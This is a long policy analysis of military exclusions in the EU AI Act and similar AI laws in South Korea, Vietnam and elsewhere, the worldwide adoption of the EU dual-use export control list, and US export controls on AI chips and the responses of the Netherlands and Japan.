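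It could also have been an oversight. Slovenia's text would have freed general-purpose AI from the Act's requirements, so nobody needed to ask whether the military exclusion covered it. The reasons in Recital 24, such as the operational needs of security agencies, apply to models as much as to systems. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) also protects national security powers without mentioning systems. An intelligence service could rely on that sentence more easily than an army buying logistics software could.

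The wording slightly favours applying the duties to a commercial sale. A ministry that trains a model for itself and never supplies it commercially has a better case for exemption, because the duties depend on placing a model on the market.

The question makes little difference for most developers, because they also sell their models to civilians in the EU and must comply with the Act anyway. The Act therefore does not block the route by which, according to the theory, EU rules should most often reach armies.

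### Too wide, or still a burden

Civil society groups think the exclusion is too wide. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticizes the 2021 drafts in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper endorsed by groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. The center objects that nobody has defined "military purposes" and asks whether the term covers peacekeepers who scan faces and read emotions on a humanitarian mission. It also argues that no one can tell in advance whether a technology will serve national security alone. It cites the Pegasus spyware, which was nominally for national security but which law enforcement agencies allegedly also used and abused.

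The center wanted to confine the exclusion to military operations under the EU's foreign and security policy, and to have national security uses assessed for necessity and proportionality. The legislators widened the exclusion instead. The center's fear that governments could revive banned systems by invoking national security therefore applies even more to the final text than to the drafts it criticised.

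Statewatch repeats a warning from journalists that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests by citing national security. It adds that this may be more complicated in practice. One reason is the Court's definition of a national security threat in *La Quadrature du Net*, which most protests would not meet. But someone would have to bring a case, and the surveillance might be secret.

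Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the exemption leaves military AI largely unregulated while the line between civilian and military AI blurs. He also said that the Act doesn't explicitly address dual-use systems. Its articles don't use the term, but Recital 24 does cover products with both civilian and military customers. The timing of checks is a more serious gap. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that a check at the point of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how a developer collected its data or trained its model.

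Military AI that falls outside the Act is still subject to other rules. Gambula pointed to defence procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Constantino and van der Linden describe a Dutch law that already requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. Both authors worry more about countries whose intelligence services have a questionable record, because the exclusion leaves each state to set its own standards.

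Noah Greene (2024) makes the opposite complaint in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, arguing that the Act will slow military AI despite the exclusion because advanced AI usually starts with commercial companies and reaches armies later. He writes that large laboratories can afford compliance staff but smaller companies may not be able to, and that Europe will fall further behind.

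Greene wrote before the Act was in force and gives no cost figures. His main example is a platform that Palantir, an American company, adapted for armies, and he doesn't show that an EU rule delayed it. Article 2(8) also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, although a company that plans to sell to civilians still has to prepare for the requirements that apply once the product is on sale. Vogiatzoglou and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law call those requirements basic.

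The two complaints are compatible because they concern different products. A company that makes targeting software only for armies can ignore the Act, as the civil society groups fear. A small company that makes drone detectors for airports and hopes to sell to armies later has to pay for compliance first, as Greene fears. Greene's account describes the conditions under which civilian rules could reach armies through their suppliers, but the same costs might instead leave armies with fewer European products to buy.

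Greene's remedy would close that route. He wants governments to fund defence AI with private companies from the first stage of development to use in the field, partly because this would help get around the Act's controls. A company that works this way would have no civilian version to adapt.

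## Comparison of AI laws: what other countries copied

South Korea and Vietnam have both passed AI laws since the EU adopted its own, and both laws exclude AI used only for defence or security. The two countries appear to have copied the EU's military exclusion along with its civilian rules. If so, the exclusion spread de jure, through legislation. It can't spread de facto, because it gives companies nothing to comply with.

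The laws may be similar for reasons other than copying. States exempted their armed forces from civilian laws long before AI existed, and drafters in different countries often start from the same international text. Drafts and committee records sometimes show where a provision came from.

### The scope clauses

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (*Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Law 134/2025/QH15) in December 2025. In the English translation, Article 1(2) exempts AI activities "exclusively for the purpose of national defense, security, and cipher". Cipher work is the encryption that protects state secrets.

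Vietnam's exclusion covers activities, whereas the EU's covers systems. Vietnam's law counts research and development as activities, so it would probably apply to a company training one model for both hospitals and the army, because that training is not exclusively military. For police, however, the Vietnamese exclusion may be wider than the EU's. It exempts "an ninh", meaning security in general, while the law's other articles refer specifically to national security. The law names no body to decide what qualifies. Providers classify their own systems by risk, so a company selling face recognition to the police would presumably be the first to judge whether it was exempt.

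South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 4(2) exempts systems that are developed and deployed "exclusively for national defense or security purposes" and designated by Presidential Decree. A product that a Korean company sells only to the army is therefore exempt only if the government has also designated it.

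Japan's AI law, Act No. 53 of 2025, has no military exclusion. In the English version on the government's Japanese Law Translation website, it directs companies to "endeavor" to use AI and to cooperate with government measures. It has no risk levels or fines, so the military would have little need for an exemption. The Act also cites AI's importance to national security as a reason to promote it.

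The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of this Framework Convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", whether or not they relate exclusively to defence. It also lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law.

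Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill, number 2338/2023, in December 2024. It exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence.

| Law | Status | Risk tiers | Military exclusion | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law 134/2025/QH15 | In force since March 2026 | High, medium and low | Defence, security and cipher | Exclusively | No body named |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | One "high-impact" category, with separate duties for generative and very large AI | Defence and national security | Exclusively, and designated | The government, by Presidential Decree |
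| Japan, Act No. 53 of 2025 | In force since 2025 | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature in September 2024 | No fixed tiers | Defence; national security is optional | Wider: "matters relating to" defence | Each government |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Senate approved it in December 2024 | Bans and a high-risk category | National defence | Exclusively | No body named in the clause |

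### South Korea's intelligence service

Lawyers disagree about how much of the Korean Act comes from Europe. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the example of the EU's and Colorado's laws. The IAPP opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the draft enforcement decree set "a starkly different course" by putting industrial promotion first.

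South Korea's AI Basic Act looks European in structure. Its high-impact category includes AI used in medical devices, hiring, loan assessments and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies that offer high-impact AI must manage risks, keep documents and provide human oversight. But the Act bans no uses of AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000. The ministry in charge will generally not impose fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters.

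The Korean government knew the EU's text and rejected parts of it. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the government opposed a list of banned systems on the grounds that only the EU had one. Two Korean digital rights groups that campaigned for a stricter law produced the report.

A parliamentary committee merged 19 bills into the Act after only two meetings of its review subcommittee. The merged text contained a new clause exempting AI for defence and national security. Chang and colleagues write that the National Intelligence Service had requested the clause. The government and the National Assembly told critics that a separate law should govern such systems, but set no date for one.

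Chang and colleagues opposed the clause, and they quote no minutes or letters showing who asked for it. The intelligence service could also have got the idea from the EU AI Act, published five months earlier. But if Chang and colleagues are right, a Korean agency wanted the exemption for its own reasons and may well have asked for it even without a European example.

### Vietnam's drafts

Vietnam's drafts look more like copies of the EU AI Act. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry posts bills for comment on its website, VIBonline. One of them, *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), dated 6 October 2025, excluded systems solely for defence, security, intelligence and cipher work. It had separate exclusions for internal development and for scientific research, as the EU AI Act does.

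Four days later, draft 5.0 of the bill (VIBonline, *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao*, 2025) still had a rule for dual-use systems. If a system was developed or used for both defence and civilian purposes, the law would still cover its civilian functions once they reached the market. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act does much the same. The law firm Baker McKenzie also saw European influence, comparing the bill's principles of human control and transparency to the EU's in *Vietnam's draft AI law*.

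The National Assembly then removed most of the similarities. The final law has no exclusion for research and no rule for dual-use systems, and its military exclusion no longer mentions intelligence. A company with a dual-use product has to infer from the word "exclusively" that the law covers its civilian sales.

The remaining list of defence, security and cipher work seems to be a Vietnamese formula. VIBonline's *So sanh phien ban 5.0 vs ban trinh UBTVQH* (2025) shows that a draft of an earlier statute, the Law on Digital Technology Industry, excluded products and services for the same three purposes. That draft did not include the word "only", so unlike the narrower AI law, it would have exempted a product that served the army even if it also had civilian customers. The AI law's drafters might have taken "only" from the EU or South Korea, or added it independently.

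Other parts of Vietnam's law do show copying. The Korean Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities "such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and understanding of language", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Vietnam's definition lists the same five abilities in the same order. Vietnamese officials were reading the Korean law. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's long summary of it, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), is dated 1 October 2025, five days before the earlier of the two drafts.

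Vietnam's next definition, of an "AI system", closely matches the EU's. It describes a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But the EU took most of this wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Chang and colleagues say South Korea used the OECD's definition too. Vietnam's drafters could therefore have taken their wording from the OECD rather than from the EU's AI Act.

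### Older exclusions

The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention comes from Article 1 of the Council's 1949 founding Statute, which puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's work. The convention repeats the phrase. Its drafters would have faced this limit even if the EU had never written an AI law.

The "exclusively" test is also older than the AI Act. A 1999 EU directive on radio equipment exempted apparatus used exclusively for defence and state security. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, exempts processing done exclusively for national defence. Brazil modelled much of that law on the GDPR, but the GDPR's security exclusion is worded differently.

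The number of these exclusions is therefore not a good measure of EU influence. The Council of Europe's clause comes from its own Statute, and South Korea's seems to come from its intelligence service. Vietnam's is the most likely of the three to come from EU law, but its final wording is closer to another Vietnamese bill than to Article 2(3). The EU may still have made such clauses easier to defend, since a minister can point out that even the strictest AI law has one, though the Korean government apparently used a different argument.

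When a country copies the EU's civilian AI rules and adds its own military exclusion, its army takes on no new legal duties. Of the four routes by which a European safeguard could reach an army, only copying could make it legally binding, and neither South Korea nor Vietnam has used that route for purely military AI.

### Whether market access played a part

Lobbying by exporters, which Bradford sees as a link from de facto to de jure spread, is unlikely to explain the Korean and Vietnamese duties for riskier AI. Both countries passed their laws before any exporter had to meet the EU's high-risk requirements. Some companies may have prepared early, but in South Korea the ministry was reassuring industry that the rules would be light. In closed meetings about an earlier bill, it told companies that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views", according to Chang and colleagues.

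The civilian rules in these laws could still help European safeguards reach armies indirectly, by making a second version of a product less profitable. Vietnam requires high-risk systems to keep operation logs and allow human intervention. If a log built for the EU also satisfies Vietnam, a company has no reason to make a version without it for civilian customers there. Armies would then have to cover more of the cost of that version, and the company would be more likely to sell them the one with the log.

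This works only where the requirements match. According to the International Trade Administration, South Korea's duties for the largest models apply above 10²⁶ training operations, a measure of the computing power used to build a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds has extra duties in the EU but not the corresponding ones in South Korea, so it could still have a reason to make a less restricted version for Korean customers.

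South Korea also uses government purchasing to encourage AI assessments. Companies only have to try to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights, but government agencies are to give priority to products that have been assessed. A revised decree sets out which AI products get priority in public procurement, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). If a Korean defence agency buys an assessed product for this reason, the assessment results from Korea's purchasing rules rather than from the EU market.

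### What governments have agreed on military AI

Governments discuss rules for military AI mainly in diplomatic meetings. In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on how armies should use the technology. Three months later, its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which exempts defence AI.

The summit was the second on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which says that humans should remain responsible for the use of military AI. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

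None of these documents is legally binding, and a government that declines to sign loses no customers, whereas a company that ignored an EU product rule would. The United States could endorse the Seoul document, decline the A Coruña one, and go on buying and selling the same weapons.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including most EU members but not China or Russia. The endorsing countries agree to review new weapons for legality, test military AI against its intended uses, train its operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

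Several of these measures resemble the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which also include testing and human oversight. A supplier that added an off switch for an army might therefore seem to be following the EU when it was actually helping the army carry out the Declaration. The Declaration does not bind companies, so the army would have to ask for the switch in a contract.

The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva could produce binding law. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Under its latest mandate, the group was to develop the elements of an instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government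 can block a text. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

Many governments want to move faster. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York that are open to countries outside the Geneva treaty. Russia voted against the resolution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The resolution does not bind governments, and a treaty would bind only those that joined it.

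In all three forums, governments join because other governments persuade them or because they want a say in the text. A country with a small defence market can take part on the same terms as a country with a large one, and the Netherlands started REAIM without offering or withholding access to Dutch buyers. The size of the EU's market gives it no comparable advantage in these talks. The governments best placed to ignore an agreement are also among the largest developers and buyers of military AI.

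## Comparison of control lists: the spread of the EU dual-use list

The EU keeps a list of dual-use items that companies may not export without a licence, and more than twenty governments outside the EU have adopted it, at least on paper. Unlike the AI Act, this rule exists because of military uses. But most of the list did not originate in the EU, and governments had reasons to copy it that have little to do with selling to Europeans.

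### How the list works

A control list describes items mainly by their technical characteristics, whereas the AI Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Suppose a company in Munich wants to send fast processors to a customer in India. It finds the list's entry for integrated circuits, compares the processor's performance with the threshold, and applies to the German authorities for a licence if the processor exceeds it. The processor stays on the list even if the customer is a hospital, although a harmless customer makes a licence more likely.

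The EU's list is Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation. It has ten categories, as the trade software company AEB explains in *Check your material master* (2026), and every entry has a code. In 3A501, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The digit after the letter, here 5, shows where the control came from. Purely military goods are on a separate list.

Some unlisted items also need a licence under "catch-all" controls. These apply if an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or has a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, according to *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021).

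### From COCOM to Annex I

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 it kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. The members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia as a member.

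The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement isn't a binding treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Three similar groups cover weapons of mass destruction and their delivery: the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

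The EU adopted its first common dual-use rules in 1994. In a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, Bora and Rueda (2025) write that the main aim was to complete the single market, not to counter new threats. Once goods could move freely between member states, a company could avoid one country's controls by exporting from another.

Annex I merges the lists of the four groups, known as the multilateral export control regimes, and makes their controls binding throughout the EU, even in Cyprus, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar. The EU therefore mostly compiled the controls and gave them legal force. Its member states helped negotiate them, but so did the United States, Japan and Russia.

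### The Liège survey

The best count of the list's adopters is in *Countries having adopted the EU dual-use list as national control list*, a University of Liège working draft by Michel and Paile from about 2021. It names 26 jurisdictions outside the EU. Only Bosnia, Norway and Panama have a clear legal link that updates their lists automatically. Another 21 update theirs by a government decision each time, although Michel and Paile are unsure whether three of these, Albania, Montenegro and Serbia, also have an automatic link. They record no updating method for Jordan or Moldova.

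| Jurisdiction | In Wassenaar? | How the list follows the EU's | Latest version recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | No | Automatic; a resolution adopts the EU list "and its amendments" | 2019 |
| Norway | Yes | Automatic | EU list as amended in 2014 |
| Bosnia | No | Automatic; a ministry publishes an official translation | None given |
| Serbia | No | Ad hoc, possibly automatic; the law requires a list in accordance with the EU's | 2017 |
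| Singapore | No | Ad hoc, by ministerial order | 2020 |
| UAE | No | Ad hoc; officials use the latest EU list in practice | 2014 |
| Philippines | No | Ad hoc; in practice the government updates after each EU update | 2017 |
| Moldova | No | No method recorded | 2002 |

Some of the copying is so literal that Norway's list still refers to "Member States", with a note explaining that these include Norway. Six jurisdictions, including Ukraine, also add their own items. Ukraine gives its additions codes with a 9 after the letter so that exporters can tell them from the copied items.

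Adoption was incomplete or out of date in some of the other countries. Laos was still preparing its list, and Thailand had published a list but not the accompanying regulation. Moldova used the 2002 version, which does not cover technology that the export control regimes added later.

### Countries that already had the duties

Five of the 26 jurisdictions belong to Wassenaar: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. They had committed to controlling Wassenaar's items whether or not they used the EU's list, so copying it gave them a convenient format but few new duties.

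Michel and Paile record that Russia's lists contain everything on the EU's list and more, in a different structure. This overlap doesn't show that Russia copied the EU, because Russia belongs to three of the four export control regimes and most likely took the controls from them. Japan's list also covers everything on the EU's and has its own structure.

The other 21 jurisdictions are better evidence of EU influence. They had made no commitment to Wassenaar, so adopting the list could create new duties for their exporters. A company in Manila may now need a Philippine licence to send certain electronics abroad, under a control that the Philippine government did not help negotiate. This is de jure spread of a dual-use rule through the EU, even if the EU did not write most of the rule.

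### Why governments copied it

Eight of those 21 have applied to join the EU, and applicants must align their laws with EU law. The Albanian, Montenegrin and Serbian statutes all require a national list that matches the EU's. But Moldova adopted the list in 2002, two decades before it applied to join, and the prospect of membership can't explain why Singapore and the UAE adopted it.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, gave every country a reason to have some control list. It obliges all states to control materials that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them, but leaves the details to each government. Michel, Sánchez and colleagues describe it in *A decade of evolution of dual-use trade control concepts* as setting only the principle of controls.

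However, the resolution doesn't explain why a government would copy the whole EU list. As Michel and colleagues point out, most of the list's items relate to conventional military uses. A government could have met its duties under the resolution with a shorter list that left out Wassenaar's controls on computers and electronics.

Convenience probably explains much of the difference. A ministry that works from the regimes' own documents has to combine four lists and keep up with changes to each. The EU does this work every year and publishes the result in all its official languages. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) fills about 250 pages, and few small countries have the engineers to write an equivalent. An exporter with offices in Germany and Singapore also benefits if both governments use the same codes.

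The EU encourages other countries to copy its list. Bromley and Brockmann write that it draws on the list in its outreach and assistance to them. The European Commission also funded a meeting of academics, officials and industry representatives who considered which parts of the 2021 regulation other countries could use. In the resulting study, the Chaudfontaine Group (2022) judged the procedure for updating the list "transposable" but some provisions on trade within the EU unsuitable.

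Other donors are active too. Uzbekistan planned its first control list with an American assistance programme but still had no list in December 2019. Michel and Paile record each country's legal provisions but not its motives, so their survey can't show how much outreach contributed.

### Access to European buyers

The Brussels Effect explains little of the list's spread. Like any export control, Singapore's copy of Annex I applies only to goods leaving the country. A Singaporean company can sell a machine tool in Hamburg whether or not Singapore has a control list. It therefore does not need to follow the EU's list to reach European customers, and has no reason to lobby its government to adopt it.

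The applicant countries are a more complicated case because joining the EU brings access to its market. But accession is an agreement between governments about a whole body of law, and the EU doesn't turn away a Serbian product because Serbia's control list is out of date.

A better commercial explanation would be supplier leverage, because other countries want access to European supplies. Michel and colleagues mention fear of economic retaliation and of supply shortages among the reasons that governments adopt export controls. A country that wants advanced equipment may have to reassure the seller's government that it won't pass the equipment on.

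The EU's own licensing rules offer a rough test of whether copying the list brought easier access to EU exports. Under the 2009 regulation, a general authorisation made it easier to export many listed items to seven countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. Canada, Japan and the United States qualified although they were not among the 26 adopters, while Singapore and the UAE had adopted the list but were not among the seven. Copying the list was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for this easier access, though it may have helped with individual licences.

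### A list without enforcement

A government can copy the list quickly, but enforcing it takes licensing staff, trained customs officers and some willingness to prosecute. Michel and colleagues reproduce a 2000 assessment that gave Kazakhstan 87% for its laws and policies, measured against Western standards, but only 40% for implementation. Kyrgyzstan scored 24% and 4%. These scores are old and don't measure the two countries' controls today, but they show how far implementation can lag behind legislation.

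EU countries also apply the list differently. National authorities issue licences and investigate violations. Bora and Rueda cite a 2011 Commission paper which found that one member state might prohibit or heavily delay an export that another allowed freely. A foreign government that copies Annex I exactly therefore doesn't commit itself to any particular decision about a sale to an army.

### The additions that Wassenaar did not agree

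For most of the list's history, it was hard to separate the EU's influence from that of the regimes, but Russia's conduct in Wassenaar has made this easier. Any Wassenaar member can veto a new control, and the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) refers to reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

Apart from a narrow power over surveillance tools, the EU had no quick way to add items that the regimes had not agreed on. Some governments acted alone in 2023. Spain put quantum computing on a national list in May, and the Netherlands added chipmaking equipment in June.

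National lists leave gaps. In the Commission's example, a Spanish company can't export a product from Spain but may sell it to a customer elsewhere in the EU, who then exports it legally. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) explains that other member states may apply the Spanish control to their own exporters, but they don't have to.

The white paper proposed adding the blocked items to Annex I either through ordinary legislation or by having the Commission itself amend the list, which it could do if the member states had accepted an international commitment to control the items. The member states unanimously endorsed such commitments on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, and the Commission took the second route.

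The new list entered into force on 15 November 2025. According to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, it included technologies that EU governments had endorsed but that the regimes could not agree on unanimously. The entries for these technologies have a 5 after the letter, as in 3A501, to distinguish them from those that the regimes agreed on.

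Wassenaar still works to some extent. The next EU update, in force since 20 November 2026, includes changes that Wassenaar and two other regimes agreed in 2025, along with further commitments by the member states.

This extended EU power, but only to a limited degree, because the Commission still needed the member states' agreement. Bora and Rueda quote the French and German defence ministers as saying that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. Bradford's observation that the EU has the least regulatory capacity in foreign and security policy still applies.

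### Chips, but not models

The additions cover much of the hardware used for advanced AI. The law firm CMS lists quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment among the 2025 items, including lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon. The 2026 update added some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

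None of these summaries mentions AI models or their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A catch-all control might still require a company to get a licence to export a model, for example if the model was for military use in an embargoed country. The United States went further in January 2025 with a rule that covered the weights of some advanced models, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

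Listing a chip affects who can buy it, but doesn't require the buyer's software to keep records or wait for human approval. If every country copied the new entries, some armies would find it harder to get computing power, but those that got it could still run whatever AI they liked.

### Who has followed

The United Kingdom has made additions similar to the EU's. It kept Annex I in its own law after leaving the EU, and in November 2026 the government put regulations before Parliament to amend its copy. The regulations cover chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. They were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

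The timing would fit a decision to follow the EU, whose Commission had announced its update in September. But the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes the technology controls to the UK's "wider international commitments" and doesn't credit the EU. The UK belongs to Wassenaar and could have made the same commitments as EU governments. Japan, another member, began controlling chipmaking equipment in 2023, two years before the EU did.

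Countries outside Wassenaar provide a cleaner test. Panama's resolution should bring in the EU's new entries automatically, because it also adopts later amendments. The Philippines and the UAE would adopt them too if they still follow the practice Michel and Paile describe. In Singapore, a minister would have to order the change. If Singapore adopted entries with a 5 in their codes, they could not have come from a Wassenaar list, and the EU would be the most likely source. Singaporean companies would then need licences because their own government had changed the law, whether or not they sold in Europe.

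## Policy record: US controls on AI chips and the response of allies

Singapore's export controls apply to goods that leave Singapore, but US controls can also apply to goods shipped between other countries, such as a machine that a German company sends from Hamburg to Shanghai. Since 2022 the United States has used this power to keep advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China.

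The stated purpose of the US chip controls is largely military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, argued in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) that large AI models are well suited to the battlefield because they can quickly condense masses of information into points a commander can act on. Because the controls cover military technology and have changed what foreign companies sell, they are a good case for testing whether market access caused the change.

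### Two ways to reach a foreign product

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to American export regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Controlled content broadly means American parts or software that would themselves need a licence for that destination, so an ordinary American screw does not count.

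Whether the foreign direct product rule covers a product depends on how it was made. A machine with no American parts can come under the regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the main equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. The rule has about a dozen versions, each limited to particular goods, destinations or customers.

Suppose a German company sells an industrial measuring machine to a Chinese customer for $1 million, and the machine contains $260,000 of controlled American parts. That is 26% of its value, so American regulations apply. The company must check whether selling this type of machine to this customer requires an American licence. If it does, the company must apply to the US government, and also to the German authorities if German law requires a licence.

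The company replaces one American sensor with a Japanese one, which reduces the cost of the American parts to $240,000, or 24% of the machine's value. That share is below the de minimis threshold, so the company can ship the machine without a US license unless a direct product rule covers it.

Since December 2024, US regulations have covered certain types of chipmaking machine bound for China if they contain even one chip from a factory that runs American equipment. A South Korean machine for making advanced chips could be covered even if it has no American parts, because its controller uses a chip from such a factory in Taiwan. The machine's manufacturer can hardly argue that its controller chip is an exception, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip factory uses at least one relevant American tool. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington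 think tank, concludes in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the rule treats practically all the world's chips as American.

BIS also abolished the 25% allowance for the same types of machine if they contain a controlled American chip. The German company could avoid the rule by changing one supplier, while the South Korean company would have to find a chip made without any American tools.

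### The first chip rules

BIS announced the first set of controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and some of the equipment for making advanced chips. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support the production of certain chips in China. Foreign factories make many of the chips that American companies design, so BIS added two versions of the direct product rule to cover chips made abroad.

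The controls applied to the whole of China because a narrower policy had failed. For years the United States had blocked sales of advanced chips to customers openly connected with the Chinese military, while allowing sales of them to commercial companies. According to CSIS, this stopped direct sales but mostly failed to stop shell companies from buying for the military. The United States gave up on distinguishing military from commercial customers because it could not tell where the chips would end up. The EU AI Act relies on a similar distinction when it exempts systems for exclusively military purposes.

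Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, designed to stay below the limits, while it went on selling its best chips elsewhere. BIS later judged that the weaker chips were almost as good for training AI models, and in October 2023 it tightened the limits to include them. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained the Nvidia H800 chips on which it trained its R1 model. The rule for China did not lead Nvidia to sell weaker chips to customers in Japan or Brazil, so the product change did not spread as the iPhone's charging port did.

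### What the Netherlands and Japan put into law

The United States couldn't keep chipmaking equipment out of China by itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies also make important equipment. One American official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

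In March 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments announced controls of their own, reportedly as part of a deal with Washington. Neither government needed new legislation. In June the Dutch government issued a regulation requiring licences for advanced chipmaking machines, under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states control additional items for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to control 23 more types of equipment.

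The Netherlands and Japan both stopped well short of the American rules. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that he expected the deal to leave Dutch and Japanese engineers free to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. He also expected that neither country would adopt anything like the Entity List, the American list of foreign companies and institutions subject to special licence requirements, or restrict goods specifically because a Chinese company wanted them for building its own chipmaking equipment.

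The United States generally presumed it would refuse a licence to sell controlled chips to China, which made the licence requirement close to a ban. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply that presumption.

When CSIS surveyed the allies' laws in early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had already received exemptions from the American equipment rules, as the last column shows.

| Government | What its own law covered | What it lacked | Exempt in December 2024? |
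|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced chipmaking machines, from September 2023 | A direct product rule, a list of restricted companies, limits on engineers' services for chipmaking | Yes |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, from July 2023 | A direct product rule and limits on chipmaking services; its list of restricted users covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Yes |
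| South Korea | An industrial secrets law that it used to stop some technology transfers to China | A direct product rule; equipment controls equivalent to the American ones | No |
| Taiwan | Limits on citizens and companies that help China's chip industry | A direct product rule | No |

Companies can use gaps in export controls. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS describes, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no direct product rule.

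The delay before the new equipment controls took effect also gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### Pressure or shared interest

Timing alone cannot show whether the allies adopted their controls because of American pressure or because they shared Washington's concern about Chinese weapons. They announced their controls five months after the United States did, which is consistent with pressure. But the gap would look the same if all three governments were worried and the United States acted first because it had the most flexible export control system.

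The Dutch government's stated reason doesn't establish its motive either. The article it used allows national controls only for public security or human rights, so it had to give one of those reasons. The omissions are also ambiguous, because the allies may have given in to only part of what Washington asked for or agreed with only part of it.

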